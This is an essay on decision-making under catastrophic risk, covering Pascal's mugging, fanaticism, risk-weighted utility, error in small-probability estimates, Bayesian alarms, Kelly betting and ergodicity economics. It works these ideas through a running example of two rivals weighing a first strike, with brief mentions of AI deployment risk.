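Even a finite loss can dominate a decision if nothing limits its size. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow with a reward. You think there is a one in a quadrillion chance that he is telling the truth. He then names a reward worth ten quadrillion wallets, so handing yours over has the higher expected utility. If you lower your estimate of the probability, he can offset the change by promising a larger reward. An official who wants to attack a harmless neighbour can use the same trick, answering every doubt about the threat by describing a worse catastrophe.

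A theory that rejects such offers has implausible implications of its own, as Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. Suppose you have something good for certain, and someone offers to exchange it for a 99.9 percent chance of something ten times as good. That seems a fair trade. Each later offer again multiplies the prize by ten and the chance by 0.999. After 10,000 trades, your chance of getting anything is about 1 in 22,000. A theory is "reckless" if it implies that you should make every trade and accept the whole series, because you would then give up a sure good, however great, for a tiny chance of an enormous one. It is "timid" if it implies that you should reject some trade along the way, because you would then pass up a gain of any size to avoid a tiny increase in risk. The only other option is to hold that every trade is an improvement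 but the whole series is not, which means denying that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

The usual way to be timid is to put a limit on utility. For losses, this means that beyond some point a worse catastrophe hardly counts as worse. A government that placed its own destruction near the lower limit would see almost no difference between losing the country and losing the whole world.

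Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues that it is better to accept recklessness, which he calls fanaticism, because theories that avoid it require turning down attractive trades. They also either rank gambles with the same structure differently depending on the stakes, or make choices depend on absurdly small differences in probability. His oddest objection is to theories that put a ceiling on the total value of the world. Under such a theory, the value of adding to the total depends on how close it already is to the ceiling, so someone deciding how much risk to take today might need to know how well people lived in ancient Egypt. Wilkinson later defended this argument in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* against objections by Jeffrey Russell and Zachary Goodsell.

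These are good reasons to think that no tidy theory gets everything right, but weaker reasons to obey the mugger. A summary of Christian Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism* describes a middle position called permissivism, which says a person's preferences can be incomplete, so they needn't rank a modest but certain outcome either above or below a tiny chance of a vast one.

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton (2019) rejects the mugger's offer more directly by treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes. He argues that people who maximise expected utility will very probably end up poor and close to death for nothing. His other example is the St. Petersburg game, in which a coin is tossed until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if the first toss is heads and doubles with each additional toss. The expected prize is infinite, yet someone who pays $1,000 to play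 loses money 511 times out of 512. The idea of ignoring very small probabilities goes back to Nicolaus Bernoulli, who first described the game in 1713.

For a party deciding whether to strike, a cut-off sets a minimum for the strike threshold. If the party ignores chances below 1 in 10,000, no catastrophe, however large, can justify attacking a neighbour when its suspicion is below that level. But the cut-off has no effect in most of the cases that matter. With a loss of 1,000 and a safe first strike, for example, the threshold is 0.2 percent, or 1 in 500, which few people would call negligible.

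The result of applying a cut-off depends on how someone describes the possibilities, as Barrington (2022) points out in *Deontological decision theory*. If a rival could attack in ten ways, each with a probability of 1 in 20,000, a planner who lists them separately ignores them all, while one who lists "an attack" has to take a 1-in-2,000 risk seriously. Barrington adds that people who exclude a possibility stop caring whether it becomes less likely or how bad it would be. A cut-off may be tolerable as a defence against muggers, but only if the planner groups similar dangers before applying it.

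### Giving the worst case more weight

All these proposals change the size of the loss or the probability. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility leaves both alone and lets a party give bad results more weight because they are bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the formula. List an act's possible outcomes from worst to best, with utilities *u*₁ to *uₙ*. Let *P*₂ be the probability of getting the second-worst outcome or better, *P*₃ the probability of getting the third-worst or better, and so on. The act's value is

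*u*₁ + *f*(*P*₂)(*u*₂ − *u*₁) + *f*(*P*₃)(*u*₃ − *u*₂) + … + *f*(*Pₙ*)(*uₙ* − *uₙ*₋₁).

The party starts with the value of the worst outcome, since it is sure to get at least that much. It then adds the value of each improvement multiplied by *f*(*P*), where *P* is the probability of getting that improvement and the risk function *f* expresses the party's attitude to risk. If *f* leaves probabilities unchanged, the result is ordinary expected utility. A cautious party uses a function that shrinks probabilities, such as *f*(*P*) = *P*².

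With that function, an act with a 1 percent chance of ruin has a 0.99 chance of survival, which squares to 0.9801, so ruin gets the remaining weight of 1.99 percent. Squaring roughly doubles the weight of any small chance of the worst outcome. In the game where mutual restraint is worth 10 and striking first is safe, it lowers the strike threshold from 12 to 6 percent for a loss of 20, and from 0.2 to 0.1 percent for a loss of 1,000. This change is moderate compared with putting survival before everything else. Squaring doesn't change the choice if both acts lead either to ruin or to the same good outcome, because the act with the better chance of survival is then preferred under any risk function that rises with the probability.

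The best evidence that people think this way comes from a pair of choices devised by Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. Most also prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. No assignment of utilities makes both preferences maximise expected utility. The squared function produces both if $5 million is worth twice as much as $1 million.

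The drawback is a kind of inconsistency over time. The second choice can be treated as a draw from 100 tickets, 89 of which pay $1 million whichever option the person picks. Before the draw, the cautious person chooses the certain million. If they then learn that their ticket is one of the other 11, following the same rule means switching to the gamble. Critics also object that such rules can lead people to turn down free information. A government, for example, could refuse to look at intelligence about a rival because it might upset a cautious plan.

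### Extinction against subordination

The calculations so far have assigned a single value to ruin. This works when both actions risk the same kind of ruin, but a first strike might start a war that kills everyone, while restraint might end in permanent subordination. The party then has to decide how much worse one outcome is than the other.

Let a free future be worth 1, extinction 0, and life under permanent subordination *v*. Suppose striking carries a 5 percent chance of extinction and restraint a 10 percent chance of subordination, and that the party otherwise remains free. Striking is worth 0.95, and restraint is worth 0.9 + 0.1*v*. Striking is therefore better only if *v* is less than 0.5, that is, if life under subordination is worth less than half as much as a free future.

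Against the same 10 percent chance of subordination, the risk of extinction at which striking stops being worthwhile varies widely with *v*.

| Value of subordination *v* | Striking is better only if its extinction risk is below |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 5% |
| 0 | 10% |
| −1 | 20% |

If the fate of the whole species were at stake, maxipok would recommend the strike whatever the value of *v*, because striking lowers the chance of disaster from 10 percent to 5 percent. Caution about risk doesn't settle whether to strike, since using the squared function moves the break-even value of *v* only from 0.5 to 0.49.

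Two considerations tend to raise *v*. First, a conquered people, unlike an extinct one, may later regain its freedom. If subordination itself is worth 0.2 but has a 60 percent chance of ending early enough to restore nearly everything, its overall value is about 0.68, and restraint is better. Second, the people making the decision may have more to lose from subordination than most of the population. A ruling group that expects to be executed after a defeat may set *v* near zero, while most people could expect to keep much of what makes life worth living. A review of the decision should therefore check whose estimate of *v* was used.

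### Can caution favour extinction?

The last row of the table assumes that life under permanent subordination is worse than no life at all. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) argues that a cautious decision rule can favour human extinction if such futures are possible. His target is longtermism, the view that the most urgent priority is to secure a long and good future for humanity.

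Pettigrew imagines a donor choosing between leaving things as they are, giving to a Happy Future Fund that makes extinction less likely, and giving to a Quiet End Foundation that works for a painless end to humanity. He considers four possible futures, including a long miserable one in which humanity survives for a billion years but most people live in constant suffering, perhaps enslaved to a small oligarchy. He measures utility in years of extremely happy human life. The last column applies the squared risk function to his figures.

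| Future | Utility | Probability as things stand | Weight after squaring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
| Long but mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | about 99% | about 98% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 | about 2% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 2 in 10 million |

Each charity changes the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the other futures gain or lose in proportion. Under expected utility, the Happy Future Fund is clearly best because the long happy future is a hundred times more likely than the long miserable one. Donating to the fund adds about a billion units. Squaring gives the long miserable future 2,000 times the weight of the long happy one, so making all long futures less likely becomes an improvement. The Quiet End Foundation then comes out about 18 million units ahead of doing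 nothing, and the Happy Future Fund comes last.

Pettigrew gives two possible reasons for using a cautious rule in moral decisions. People may be entitled to apply their own attitude to risk in moral choices, as they do in private ones, or they may have to respect the attitudes of everyone affected, and most populations are cautious. In the published version, Pettigrew says he means the result as a challenge to longtermism, not as an argument for hastening extinction.

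Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, rejects cautious rules for moral choices and asks people to consider each decision as part of a whole series. Over a long series, good and bad luck tend to even out, so all but the most cautious people would prefer that everyone consistently choose the option with the highest expected value. This argument is persuasive for choices such as which hospital to fund, but less so for a terminal outcome, because it ends the series and no later luck can make up for it.

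Another reply is that people should respect each other's attitudes to risk, but that this tells them nothing about the distant future. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* argues that no known way of combining different people's interests both respects their attitudes to risk and works when the choice affects who will exist. A person who exists in only some outcomes has no overall prospect that a cautious rule could assess. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* adds that present choices also affect what attitudes to risk future people will have, so there is no fixed set of attitudes to respect. Neither argument helps with a choice that affects only people already alive, such as a government deciding whether to risk their lives to avoid their enslavement.

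*Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* also argues that, in both kinds of choice, even a very cautious person might do better to make the worst futures less likely than to rule them out by ending humanity. Pettigrew's numbers support this. The Quiet End Foundation reduces the chance of the long miserable future by only about one in a trillion. A charity that achieved the same reduction without making extinction more likely would score slightly higher under the squared rule.

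## Estimate the small probability

The strike threshold is useful only with good estimates of how likely the rival is to attack and how likely the party's own strike is to end in ruin. Both probabilities may be very small, and very small probabilities are hard to estimate. Few past cases exist to check them against, and a mistake in the reasoning can easily be more likely than the event itself.

### When the calculation may be wrong

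An expert who calculates the probability of a catastrophe is really giving the probability that it happens if the expert's argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write the full probability as

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*),

where *X* is the catastrophe, *A* is the soundness of the argument, and the vertical bar means "given". Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is also one in a thousand. The first term is then about one in a billion and the second is one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. Refining the calculation until it gives one in a trillion would change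 almost nothing.

Ord and colleagues think that one in a thousand is an optimistic estimate of the chance that an argument is flawed. By one estimate, journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them.

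An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its arithmetic. Lord Kelvin underestimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the theory but left lithium-7's contribution out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because two teams' software used different units.

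Particle colliders are the paper's main test case. Some people feared that a collision might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole planet. A 1999 analysis put this risk at less than 2 in a billion per year for the collider at Brookhaven, using an argument with about 30 steps. Even a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step gives such an argument a 0.3 percent chance of being flawed. The safety case did have a gap, because it relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that this is weak evidence, since nobody could have observed the opposite. Their corrected estimate was still reassuring, at less than one in a trillion per year.

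A physicist put the chance of disaster from the Large Hadron Collider below 1 in 10⁴⁰. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) argues that the chance of error in such an estimate is far larger than the estimate itself.

The best remedy is a second, independent argument. If each argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. For example, a 2008 safety study of the Large Hadron Collider argued that any black holes the collider made would evaporate, and that if they did not, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers still observe.

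One objection is that this reasoning forbids everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues answer that not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. They also apply the method to their own paper and conclude that, even if there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong, the one-in-a-billion estimate should rise to about one in ten million.

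For the two rivals, the possibility of error affects the estimated risk of both restraining and striking. Suppose a party's intelligence service puts the chance of attack at one in a million, and its military planners put the chance of ruin from a one-sided strike at the same figure. If each estimate has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, and the true figure in that case is 30 percent, both probabilities rise to 3 percent. With a very large loss and the earlier ruin probabilities of 0.9 for a party that restrains while the other strikes and 0.5 if both strike, the strike threshold rises from 0.00025 percent to 7 percent. The 3 percent chance of attack is below the new threshold, so the party should restrain. If it had corrected only the intelligence estimate, it would have compared that 3 percent with the old threshold of 0.00025 percent and attacked.

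### Reading an alarm

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which new evidence should change a probability. Suppose the chance of an attack on any one day of a crisis is 0.1 percent. A warning system detects 95 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 percent of quiet days. Over 100,000 such days there would be 100 attacks, of which the system would detect 95. It would also give 999 false alarms on the 99,900 quiet days. So only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, or 8.7 percent, would be real. As a formula,

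P(attack | alarm) = *dπ* / (*dπ* + *f*(1 − *π*)),

where *π* is the prior probability of an attack, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate.

Whether a chance of 8.7 percent justifies a strike depends on the party's threshold. A party that can strike safely and would lose 20 if attacked has a threshold of 12 percent, so it should wait. A strike is justified for a party that faces a very large loss and whose one-sided strike carries a 1 percent risk of ruin, because its threshold is 2.4 percent. But if that risk is really 5 percent, its threshold is 11 percent and it should wait too.

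The probability of an attack after an alarm depends heavily on the prior and the false-alarm rate. The values below are for a detection rate of 95 percent.

| Prior probability of attack | 5% false alarms | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 1.9% | 8.7% | 49% |
| 1% | 16% | 49% | 91% |

Perfect detection would raise the probability that an alarm is real from 8.7 percent to only 9.1 percent. A government that wants to trust its alarms should therefore focus on preventing false ones. It should also set the prior before the alarm sounds, because an official who raises the prior in response to the alarm and then applies Bayes' rule counts the same evidence twice.

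A second sensor helps as much as a second argument does, provided its errors are independent of the first's. If two sensors with these error rates fail independently, an alarm from both makes an attack 90 percent likely. But if half of each sensor's false alarms come from a fault that sets off both, the probability is only about 15 percent. Anyone who reports that two systems agree should also find out what could cause both to be wrong.

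### How people weigh small chances

Decision-makers who correctly calculate a probability of 8.7 percent may still give it a different weight. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, measured how people weigh stated probabilities. They asked 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford to choose repeatedly between certain amounts and gambles, 28 with gains and 28 with losses. They used these choices to work out the certain amount that each student considered equivalent to each gamble. A 1 percent chance of losing $400 costs $4 on average, but the median student considered it as bad as losing $14 for certain.

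They summarised the results for losses with the weighting function

*w*(*p*) = *p*^*δ* / (*p*^*δ* + (1 − *p*)^*δ*)^(1/*δ*),

with *δ* at 0.69. It gives a 1 percent chance a weight of about 4 percent and a 50 percent chance a weight of about 45 percent. The 8.7 percent chance of attack gets about 16 percent. Officials who used that weight as if it were the probability would cross the 12 percent threshold and strike, although their own calculation told them to wait.

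When the students had at least a 50 percent chance of losing, they preferred the gamble to an equivalent certain loss in 87 percent of their choices. A party that expects to lose may likewise be too willing to gamble on a strike.

The 4 percent figure calls for some caution. The students received a flat $25, so the losses were hypothetical. Tversky and Kahneman say the function is a good approximation only between 5 and 95 percent, and that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them altogether.

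People who learn about a danger from experience tend to make the opposite mistake. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave 100 Technion students choices from a set of six problems. Half read the odds. The others learned them by clicking two buttons, and each click showed a randomly drawn result. They could click as often as they liked before choosing one button to play for real money. One problem offered a certain loss of 3 points or a 10 percent chance of losing 32. Of the students who read the odds, 64 percent took the certain loss, compared with 28 percent of those who clicked. Across the six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points.

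Much of the gap came from small samples. The median student clicked only 15 times per problem, and 78 percent saw the rare result less often than its probability implied. Craig Fox and Liat Hadar reanalysed the data in 2006, ran a replication, and suggested that this sampling error explained the gap. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that sampling error does not explain all of the underweighting. Researchers have also found that people who read the odds and then see results reverse their preference. Offered a certain loss of 1 or a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, they at first prefer the certain loss but switch to the gamble within about five rounds.

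The dispute matters because the cause of the error affects how to correct it. If the cause is a small sample, more data would help. But more data of this kind cannot help much when the outcome is terminal, because no party still making decisions has experienced its own ruin. Its history would look safe even if the risk had been high, as with the Earth's survival. The same official may therefore overrate an attack described in this morning's briefing and underrate one that has not happened in forty years.

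### When there is only a range

Experts often cannot agree on a single probability. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares warnings about AI with the engineers' warnings before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. It argues that decision-makers have to work with imprecise and contested estimates because doing nothing is also a choice.

The standard example of such imprecision comes from Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People tend to prefer betting on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn explains this, because preferring the first urn for red implies a probability below one half, while preferring it for black implies one above one half.

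*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) explains the preference by giving the person a set of possible probabilities. The person calculates each act's expected utility under every probability in the set and chooses the act whose lowest result is highest. If the second urn could be anywhere from 30 to 70 percent red, a $100 bet on either colour is worth $30 to someone who values each dollar equally, while the same bet on the first urn is worth $50.

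Their theorem gives the axioms that lead to this rule, known as maxmin expected utility. Most are standard. The main change is to the independence axiom, which normally requires that mixing two acts with the same third act never changes their ranking. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third act has the same result whatever happens. They also add uncertainty aversion, which requires that if two acts are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. In Ellsberg's example, tossing a coin to decide which colour to bet on gives an even chance of winning, whatever the second urn holds. The axioms don't determine how wide the set of probabilities should be, so they allow both extreme and moderate pessimism.

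Suppose a party thinks the chance of attack is between 1 and 10 percent, and the loss is so large that only the probability of ruin matters. If it is sure that a one-sided strike carries a 1 percent risk of ruin, the worst case for both striking and restraint is a 10 percent chance of attack. Striking is safer in that case, as in the earlier calculation, so maxmin recommends it. But this party has assumed the worst only about its opponent. If the risk of ruin from a one-sided strike could be anywhere from 1 to 30 percent, the worst case for striking is a 32 percent risk of ruin, against 9 percent for restraint, so maxmin recommends restraint. It does so whenever the top of that range is above about 4.4 percent.

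*Objective and Subjective Rationality* separates two claims that are easy to confuse. It is "objectively rational" to choose an act if it does at least as well as the alternative under every probability in the set, and "subjectively rational" if its worst result across the set is at least as good as the alternative's. In the example, striking is never objectively rational. Even if its ruin probability is certainly 1 percent, restraint is safer when the chance of attack is only 1 percent, because the risk is 0.9 percent with restraint and 1.5 percent with a strike. An adviser who recommends the strike on maxmin grounds should not claim that the evidence requires it.

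### Precaution on every side

Many governments follow a less formal kind of worst-case reasoning called the precautionary principle. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The stronger Wingspread Declaration of 1998 calls for precautions even when cause and effect are not established, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity.

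Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) argues that the strong version of the principle gives no guidance, because regulating and doing nothing both create risks, and a rule against creating risks forbids both. He thinks the principle seems useful only because people overlook some of the risks. They notice losses more than missed gains, worry about dangers that come easily to mind, neglect probabilities, and forget that an intervention has effects elsewhere. The rivals' choice closely fits his description, since attacking is a precaution against being attacked and restraint is a precaution against starting a ruinous war.

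The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* reports Alan Randall's reply that Sunstein is attacking a straw man. Most versions of the precautionary principle apply only to severe harms, and the dangers of acting and not acting are rarely equal. With asbestos, for example, regulators who waited for proof allowed far more harm than early controls would have caused. But this reply is weaker for two armed rivals, since acting and not acting can both end in ruin. The rivals still have to compare probabilities, which the principle was supposed to make unnecessary.

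Sunstein himself defends a narrower rule. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), he recommends precautions against the worst case when catastrophe is possible. He gives three reasons: people sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe, politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later, and some dangers involve uncertainty in Frank Knight's sense, meaning that people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them.

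Stephen Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, sets four conditions for choosing the option with the least bad worst case: reliable probabilities are unavailable, the chooser cares little about gains above the minimum that this option guarantees, the other options could have unacceptable results, and the threats are realistic. A first strike will rarely qualify, because the guaranteed minimum has to be acceptable and a strike may fail and bring ruin.

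Greg Bognar objects that Gardiner's rule is redundant, because treating the unknown outcomes as equally likely and maximising expected utility gives the same advice wherever the rule applies. Assuming equal probabilities would be dangerous for the rivals, because treating "attack" and "no attack" as equally likely gives a 50 percent chance of attack, which is above most of the thresholds calculated so far. Counting attacks by air and by sea as separate outcomes raises the chance to 67 percent. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, calls the assumption of equal probabilities "essentially arbitrary".

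In the same paper he rejects the common complaint that worst-case reasoning requires infinite aversion to risk, which depends on the probabilities being known. He worries more about cost. A society facing twenty potential catastrophes might spend everything on preventing the first and have nothing left for dangers that are less terrible but 90 percent likely. He concludes that worst-case reasoning makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's and avoiding it means giving up little.

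Sunstein also thinks that complete ignorance of probabilities is rare and that officials can usually give a range. They can then check whether the same action is best across the whole range. If the chance of attack is between 1 and 5 percent, a party with a threshold of 12 percent should show restraint, because the whole range is below its threshold. A party with a threshold of 2.4 percent has to judge how seriously to take the upper end of the range, and Sunstein argues that in the hardest cases decision theory can't settle that judgment.

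## Count the exposures and price the option to wait

A state may live beside the same armed rival for a century, so it needs to know how the yearly chance of ruin accumulates. If that chance is *h* every year, the probability of surviving *n* years is (1 − *h*)^*n*.

| Annual hazard | Survives 10 years | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
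| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |

Cutting a constant hazard to a tenth makes the expected survival time about ten times as long, but the chance of surviving forever is still zero. That chance can rise above zero only if the hazard keeps shrinking. If the hazard starts at 1 percent a year and falls by 2 percent of its current value each year, the party has about a 61 percent chance of avoiding ruin forever.

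The table also assumes that the party knows the hazard. Suppose it thinks the annual hazard is either zero or 2 percent, with equal probability. The average is 1 percent, but the chance of surviving a century is 57 percent, compared with 37 percent if the hazard were known to be 1 percent. The chance is higher because a rival that poses no hazard this year will pose none in later years.

A party's own attacks also count as exposures. If each first strike carries a 5 percent chance of ruin, a government that strikes ten rivals over its history has only about a 60 percent chance of surviving all ten, even if the risk of each strike looks acceptable on its own.

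### The gambler who cannot come back

Repetition can turn even a favourable bet into near-certain ruin. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who receives tips over an unreliable wire and bets on them at even money. If each tip has a 55 percent chance of being right, staking everything each time multiplies the gambler's average capital by 1.1 per bet. After 50 bets the average is 117 times the starting sum. But one wrong tip leaves the gambler broke, so the whole average comes from the case where all 50 tips are right, which has a chance of about one in ten trillion.

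Kelly's alternative was to stake a fixed fraction *f* of current capital. If *q* is the chance of winning, capital grows in the long run at a rate of

*q* log(1 + *f*) + (1 − *q*) log(1 − *f*)

per bet, which is highest when *f* = 2*q* − 1. Here the best stake is a tenth of the gambler's capital, which then grows by about 0.5 percent per bet. Staking a fifth reduces the growth to roughly zero, and anything more makes the capital shrink. In a game that never ends, Kelly's gambler eventually gets ahead of anyone who always stakes a different fraction, and stays ahead.

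A people deciding whether to go to war usually cannot stake just a tenth of its existence. If an act puts everything at risk, the fraction staked, *f*, is 1. Failure then leaves nothing, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so Kelly's criterion rejects the act however small its chance of failure. If every option carries some chance of ruin, they all get the same score and the criterion cannot rank them, which is the same problem that arises from treating ruin as infinitely bad.

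Gamblers may also have to stop before they reach zero, for instance because a lender calls in a debt. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Induced Apparent Risk Aversion in Nonergodic Multiplicative Growth*, model a game that ends when wealth falls to a threshold and then pays out less than the threshold. They prove that if wealth changes continuously and could reach the threshold in the time available, the best fixed stake is always below Kelly's. It is far below Kelly's when wealth is close to the threshold. An observer who overlooked the threshold would think the gambler unusually timid, although the gambler's attitude to risk is the same at every level of wealth.

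They also find an exception when wealth moves in jumps and the payout is generous. For example, suppose a gambler has 105, and the game ends with a payout of 90 if their wealth falls to 100 or below. Losing a bet of 22 percent would leave about 82, so the payout of 90 softens the loss, and the best stake can be larger than Kelly's. A leader who would lose office after a small defeat, and would lose nothing more after a large one, has a similar reason to gamble.

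### Does expected utility need repair?

The physicist Ole Peters and his collaborators think economists have been using the wrong kind of average. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (Peters and Adamou, 2018) describes a bet on a fair coin that raises a gambler's wealth by 50 percent on heads and cuts it by 40 percent on tails. The average wealth of many gamblers grows by 5 percent a round. But one head and one tail multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so any single gambler loses about 5 percent a round in the long run. If everyone starts with $100, the average after 100 rounds is about $13,000, while the median gambler has 52 cents.

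A quantity is ergodic if its average over many parallel cases equals its average over time in a single case, which is not true of wealth in the coin game. Peters and Adamou argue that a person lives through only one history and so should maximise the long-run growth of wealth. When gains and losses are proportional to wealth, this leads to the same choices as expected utility theory with a logarithmic utility function. They show that other kinds of wealth dynamics correspond to other utility functions, so on their view people's circumstances explain much of what economists attribute to personality. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) had made the stronger claim that this approach often removes the need for utility theory.

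The trap is a practical problem for software that learns by maximising its average reward. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) reports that software trained with a standard method on a version of the coin game learned a strategy less harmful than always playing the largest stake, but still ended up with less than it started with.

Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, reply that expected utility theory does not assume that anyone receives the average, and that it applies equally well to a choice one person makes once. They also give a case where the growth rule leads to a bad choice. Someone with $10,000 must choose between two processes, each lasting three rounds. Process A is certain to divide their wealth by 1,000 each round, which leaves a thousandth of a cent at the end. In each round of process B, their wealth has a 9,999 in 10,000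 chance of growing tenfold, and otherwise it is divided by 10 to the power of 200,000. B has a more than 99.9 percent chance of ending at $10 million. Yet A has the higher average growth rate, because it loses three factors of ten per round while B loses an average of 19.

Some economists object that the growth rule fits only one attitude to risk. Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, illustrates this with an investor who can choose between a risky asset, with average return *μ* and volatility *σ*, and a safe one that returns *r*. Under a common form of expected utility theory, the investor should put a fraction (*μ* − *r*)/(*γσ*²) of their wealth into the risky asset, where *γ* is their degree of risk aversion. The growth rule sets *γ* to 1 for everyone. Toda grants that this objection will not convince anyone who rejects expected utility theory. His own objection is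 that the programme has produced few testable predictions, which is why he calls it pseudoscience.

That charge seems too strong, since Peters and Adamou predict that people will behave more cautiously when gains and losses are proportional to wealth than when they are fixed sums. They cite experiments that support this. Doctor and colleagues dispute one such experiment, in which participants chose between gambles in 312 rounds and only ten of those rounds counted. Proportional changes are harder to work out than fixed ones, and that difficulty alone could make people cautious.

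This argument matters little to a party facing ruin, because neither side recommends average wealth as a guide for someone who cannot start again. Expected utility theory reaches that conclusion by counting everything the party would have had later if it had not been ruined. Kelly accepted that if the game stops after a fixed number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler values being broke against being rich. He added that a gambler whose wife allows him to bet one dollar a week, without reinvesting his winnings, should maximise his expected winnings each week. In that case a loss doesn't affect the next bet, whereas a terminal loss prevents all later bets.

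### One gamble against a lasting hazard

Kelly's gambler can survive by betting less. A party facing a lasting hazard may instead have a chance to end it with a single act, such as a strike that will either remove a rival for good or ruin the attacker. To find the largest ruin probability *k* that the party should accept, we assign each period of survival a value of 1 and ruin a value of 0, and use a discount factor *g*, the weight of the next period relative to the present one.

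A future without the hazard is worth 1 + *g* + *g*² + …, or 1/(1 − *g*). If the hazard *h* applies at the end of every period, the party reaches each new period with probability 1 − *h*, and its future is worth 1/(1 − *g* + *gh*). The act gives it the safe future with probability 1 − *k*, so it should act as long as

(1 − *k*)/(1 − *g*) ≥ 1/(1 − *g* + *gh*).

The largest acceptable value is therefore

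*k* = *gh*/(1 − *g* + *gh*).

With *g* at 0.99 and *h* at 0.01, the safe future is worth 100 and the dangerous one about 50. The party wants only safety, not conquest or wealth, yet it should accept almost a 50 percent chance of immediate ruin to escape a 1 percent annual hazard.

Fearing ruin more would not make the party more cautious. If ruin is a million units worse whenever it happens, *k* stays the same, because a party that declines the gamble will eventually be ruined anyway. The value of *k* is the probability of ruin under the hazard, discounted for delay. A more patient party discounts the delay less, so it accepts a more dangerous act.

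| Discount factor *g* | Acceptable *k* if a 1% hazard lasts for ever | Acceptable *k* if it ends after ten periods |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8.3% | 5.7% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 9.1% |
| 0.999 | 91% | 9.5% |

The last column shows how much the result depends on assuming that the hazard lasts for ever. If the hazard will disappear by itself after ten periods, declining the gamble carries a total ruin probability of only 9.6 percent, so a gamble with a higher chance of ruin can't be justified, however patient the party is. *k* also falls when the party doesn't know when the hazard will end. With *g* at 0.99, a 10 percent chance of the hazard ending in each period gives a *k* of 8.4 percent, and even a 1 percent chance lowers *k* from 50 to 33 percent. Rivals change governments, sign treaties and collapse, so treating a present danger as permanent is a strong assumption.

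The assumption that the act brings permanent safety is just as strong. If a strike only halves the hazard, the acceptable *k* is 25 percent. If it brings ten safe periods and then an equally dangerous new rival appears, the acceptable *k* is 8.6 percent.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI that far surpasses human abilities. He compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that high probabilities of catastrophe are "often worth accepting". He considers only people who already exist. Each of them does face a lifelong hazard of dying, but humanity can outlive them all. When he posted the paper online, Bostrom noted that he had left out the perspective of minimising existential risk.

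Decision-makers can become reckless when they face a higher hazard than their population does. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more. Suppose a people faces an annual hazard of 0.1 percent, while its ruler has a 5 percent annual chance of being overthrown and killed. If one act would end both dangers and *g* is 0.99, the people should accept up to a 9 percent risk of ruin, and the ruler up to 83 percent.

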